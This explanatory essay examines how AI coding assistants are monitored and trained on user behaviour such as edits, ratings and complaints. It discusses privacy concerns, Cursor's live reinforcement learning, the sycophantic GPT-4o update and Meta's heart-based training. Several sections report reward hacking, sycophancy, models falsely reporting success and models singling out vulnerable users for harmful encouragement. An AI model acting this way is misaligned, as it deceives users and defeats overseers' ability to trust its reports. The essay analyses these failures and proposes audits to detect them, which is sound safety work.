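Random audits require reading conversations that nobody has reported, which are the ones users have most reason to consider private. Session logs can contain passwords, unpublished code and information about customers. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic says its privacy controls limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those users haven't sent as feedback. These controls slowed the investigation because engineers couldn't examine many of the failures they were trying to reproduce.

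Feedback that users choose to send is much better for finding the cause of a failure than for estimating how often failures happen, because people mostly send it when something goes wrong. OpenAI's Codex team used such feedback to trace individual conversations to the exact hardware involved.

Users may also not know what they are sharing. After Cherny described the five transcripts, a commenter on his reply asked whether Anthropic's staff could read any session if they had its ID, which some previous employers had forbidden. Another commenter recalled that submitting feedback was an exception to Anthropic's promise not to use business customers' data. An assistant could show users what a feedback report contains before they send it.

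Researchers have relied on logs that developers made public. Baumann and colleagues automatically removed names, contact details and passwords before releasing the data, and Stanford's ethics board exempted the study from full review. Tang and colleagues argue that developers who saved their chats in public projects did so deliberately. The team removed personal details from the episodes and did not republish the raw chats.

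A developer who publishes a chat file may not expect researchers to analyse their mistakes and frustrations, and cannot consent on behalf of a colleague or customer whose details they pasted into the chat.

Monitoring could also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Vanik's analysis counted swear words and how often the user wrote "please", which is harmless when people study their own logs. An employee who knew a manager could see such counts might stop complaining to the agent, which would lower the agent's pushback rate.

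A company could collect less data by counting pushback on the user's own computer and sending only the totals. Vanik's script already runs locally, so it could report a number without revealing any code. But nobody could check the counts from the totals alone, so the company could pay volunteers to let reviewers read a random sample of their sessions. People who agreed might do less sensitive work than those who refused, so the company would need to compare the two groups' tasks and pushback totals before applying the results to everyone.

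## What happens when assistants are trained on user behaviour?

A company that counts its users' corrections can also use them to train the assistant to do more of the kind of work that users keep, and less of the kind that they undo or complain about. Such behaviour is implicit feedback, because the company infers what users think from what they do. Some companies also collect explicit ratings, such as thumbs-up clicks.

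### From a keystroke to a changed model

Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, is a simple example. It predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or carries on without it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trains the model behind Tab on these choices.

First, the editor records what the programmer did. A programmer can ignore a suggestion without pressing a key, so the editor needs a rule for when to record a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system that records one if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who takes 15 seconds to read a good suggestion could therefore be recorded as rejecting it.

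Next, Cursor turns the choice into a reward, a number that training tries to increase. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model gets a higher reward by showing nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

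Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make high-reward choices more likely. This requires choices made by the current version, so Cursor releases each new version and collects fresh data from it. One cycle took about two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The training seems to have mainly removed suggestions that programmers didn't want. These figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

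### What each signal rewards

| Signal | What it rewards | How a model could earn it without better work |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating, such as a thumbs-up | Answers that please people enough to make them click | Flattery |
| Acceptance | Suggestions that look right at the time | Plausible code with a hidden fault |
| Later edits | Work that people leave alone | Faults that nobody notices, or no edits at all |
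| Pushback | Work that draws no complaint | Reports that hide a failure |

Companies can learn more from a user's edit than from a click. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train an assistant on edits. Suppose an assistant's email begins "Dear Sir or Madam" and the user changes this to "Hi Ana". Training can treat the edited email as the correct answer, treat it only as better than the draft, or penalise the assistant more when the user edits more. The second is safer when users fix only some of the problems, because the edited email may still be far from what they want.

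Misra and colleagues tested the first two ways with AI models simulating users who had hidden style preferences. When the simulated users fixed everything, training on their edited summaries as correct answers reduced later editing by 43%. When they fixed only some things at a time, the reduction was under 2%. Training on both signals together reduced editing by 78% and 62% respectively. For emails, though, treating edits only as preferences worked best. Real users also leave faults in because they are tired or haven't noticed them, but the simulation did not include this.

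A complaint can show what was wrong even if the user never edits anything. Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the model reassess its answer after seeing the user's reply. For each token, a word or part of a word, they calculate

log [*P*(token, given the conversation and the reply) / *P*(token, given the conversation)].

If the result is negative, the user's reply has made that token less likely, and training makes the model less likely to write it next time. In one example, a user asked for only "yes" or "no", and the model answered "YES, water is wet". The user's complaint makes the extra words less likely, so nobody has to label them as a mistake.

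The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. One, Qwen3-8B, improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general chat. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on the chat test but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard prompts, mostly maths and coding. The models evidently learned something useful from ordinary conversations, although most of the gains were small.

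### Is the feedback too noisy?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) is more cautious. It found that feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later parts of conversations, but that some users praised a model for helping them get around its safety rules. Rewarding every answer that drew praise would encourage models to give this kind of help.

Feedback is also hard to identify automatically. Given whole conversations, the AI model Liu and colleagues used found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. A newer model might do better.

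Researchers tested whether complaints help with training by having a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint. They then trained two smaller models on the rewrites. Including the complaint raised the smaller models' scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. One possible reason is that learning to guess unstated wishes makes a model follow clear instructions less closely.

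Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the scoring instead. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. WildBench also uses an AI judge, so the same bias could have hidden some of the benefit in Liu and colleagues' study.

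Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't settle the question, because they revised single answers and did not train a model on them. They also used another AI to judge whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its judgements agreed only weakly with a person's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24). Their evidence is better for answers in which they had planted errors, where the agreement was 0.81 and simulated feedback raised the smaller model's success from 43% to 78%.

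About half of the real feedback was discarded because it didn't apply to everyone. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Training a shared model on that complaint could make it give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

### Cursor's live training of a coding agent

Cursor applies the same idea to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than to simulate the programmer. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens from real sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

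Cursor uses two measures of these reactions to compare versions of its agent. Heule and Katz describe both in *Continually improving our agent harness*. The first, the "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code that remains in the project after a set time. For the second, a language model reads users' replies to judge whether the agent succeeded. If a user moves on to the next feature, it probably did, but if they paste in an error message, it probably didn't.

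In live comparisons, training Composer 1.5 on user behaviour increased the persistence of its edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies from users by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% sooner, which alone may have pleased users. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these modest improvements.

Cursor reports two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. In one case, the model was Cursor's Composer, which has to make tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

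In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after seeing the rate of edits fall. Simply penalising questions would have been a poor solution because many misunderstandings in session logs begin with an incomplete request, so the company has to distinguish useful questions from evasive ones.

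Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions rather than on users' live reactions. The main reward depends on the quality of the solution, with extra rewards for qualities such as coding style and communication. One penalty applies when the agent creates a to-do list and leaves items unfinished. Staff also watched for unwanted habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to correct them. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's benchmark, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. Cursor attributes the gain to further training on code and to the simulated sessions, so it is not evidence for live training.

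### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect.

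Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released the update because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

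The trial with users was a weak check on this particular change because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training had rewarded the model for getting a thumbs-up. The testers' unease was one of the few pieces of evidence that didn't depend on what users liked in the moment.

OpenAI now promises to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even if the metrics look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

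### More hearts, less help

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta measured the effect of user ratings more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained versions of Meta's Llama model using the heart emojis people could leave on its answers. Only about one answer in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which answers would get one, and included its predictions in Llama's training reward alongside helpfulness and safety. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of three versions.

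| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. Goodbyes increased because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and repeated "bye" turn after turn when a user typed gibberish.

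Han and colleagues had good reasons to choose hearts. People who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant a week or two later. Predicted hearts also correlated at 0.95 with actual hearts across ten earlier versions of the model, but those versions had not been trained to earn hearts. A heart prompted by an unnecessary goodbye is much weaker evidence of satisfaction than one left after a good conversation.

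### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

Before these cases became public, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how much worse the problem could become. The researchers repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from AI-simulated users.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to talk them out of the trip or to tell them that the booking had succeeded, much like a coding agent that falsely reports a task as complete.

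In another setting, the model advised people tempted by harmful behaviour, such as drug abuse. The researchers set the share of users likely to reward encouragement at only 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Attempts to prevent harmful behaviour had mixed results. When an AI filter removed harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from booking, which was harder to detect. Adding safety examples did little in the advice setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase in either after the harmful training.

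Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected manipulation and designed the simulated users to reward it. Their results show that models can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but not how often this happens with real users. The later cases at OpenAI, Meta and Cursor confirm that models trained on real users' reactions can learn unwanted ways of earning reward. None shows a model singling out a vulnerable minority, although averages across all users would be unlikely to reveal this.

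### Fewer complaints or fewer failures?

Suppose an agent fails at 20 of 100 tasks, and its users notice and complain about 16 of the failures. After training, they complain about only eight. The agent may now fail at ten tasks, with users still noticing 80% of the failures. Or it may still fail at 20, with users noticing only 40%. A reward based on complaints is the same either way, but users miss two failures in the first case and 12 in the second.

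The improvements that Cursor reported for Composer 1.5 can't separate these possibilities, although nothing in them suggests that Composer learned to hide faults.

Users' habits also affect what a model learns. Someone who tries every finished feature will complain about a false report, while someone who believes the report may reward it. Williams and colleagues' results raise the possibility that an agent could learn to recognise the users who check and report honestly only to them, though they did not test coding agents. Tasks that people refuse to delegate produce no feedback, so live training may help least with the work users least trust the assistant to do.

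Several checks could show whether an assistant has improved or its failures have become harder to notice.

| Check, before and after training | If the work has improved | If failures have become harder to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Experts examine a random sample, including work that drew no complaint | They find fewer faults | They find as many faults as before |
| Reviewers compare the agent's reports with records of its actions | False claims don't increase | False claims may increase |
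| The company follows code that users kept for several months | It needs fewer repairs | It needs as many repairs, but later |
| The company compares users who check thoroughly with those who rarely do | Complaints fall in both groups | Complaints fall mainly among those who rarely check |

These checks work best if they aren't part of the training reward. Once a company trains the model to pass an audit, it needs another way to find out whether the audit still works. AI judges could make audits cheaper, but they missed subtle manipulation in experiments by Williams and colleagues and genuine corrections in those by Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

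Cursor says it checks whether several measures move consistently instead of optimising a single one. This helps if one measure can fail without the others failing too. How many edits users keep and how often they complain both depend on users noticing faults, so agreement between these two measures is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and an expert's review.

Experts can't thoroughly review a new model every five hours, and some faults take months to appear. A company could release updates quickly but audit a sample every week, and keep older versions to return to if the audit finds a problem.

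### Evidence of what users want, or a proxy?

Supporters of live training can argue that behaviour is the most realistic evidence available. Misra and colleagues point out that people edit an assistant's work because they need the result, which gives them a reason to get it right. Han and colleagues add that paid raters follow researchers' guidelines, which may not match what users care about. Simulated users make errors too, such as requesting extra work that the real person never wanted.

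Jackson and colleagues also argue that people with a job to finish are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempt at reward hacking becomes a bug report that helps Cursor improve its training. But they say a higher reward means a better model if "our reward truly captures what users want".

Critics doubt that this condition will hold under heavy training. Complaints, hearts and kept edits are proxies, measurable substitutes for what people want. A proxy that is accurate in ordinary use can become misleading when a model is trained to increase it, because the model also learns ways to raise the number without providing the benefit. Williams and colleagues expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective. Users also can't report a hack they don't notice. Cursor discovered its agent's evasive questions through monitoring.

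Much of the disagreement is about how well users can judge the result. A programmer can read a one-line suggestion before accepting it, so acceptance is fairly good evidence that the suggestion was useful. A user who receives a confident report after an agent has worked for hours can check much less of the work. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such long tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome. That may be true when a button doesn't work, but a user could be delighted with a website that stores its customers' passwords insecurely, and training would then reward the model for building it.
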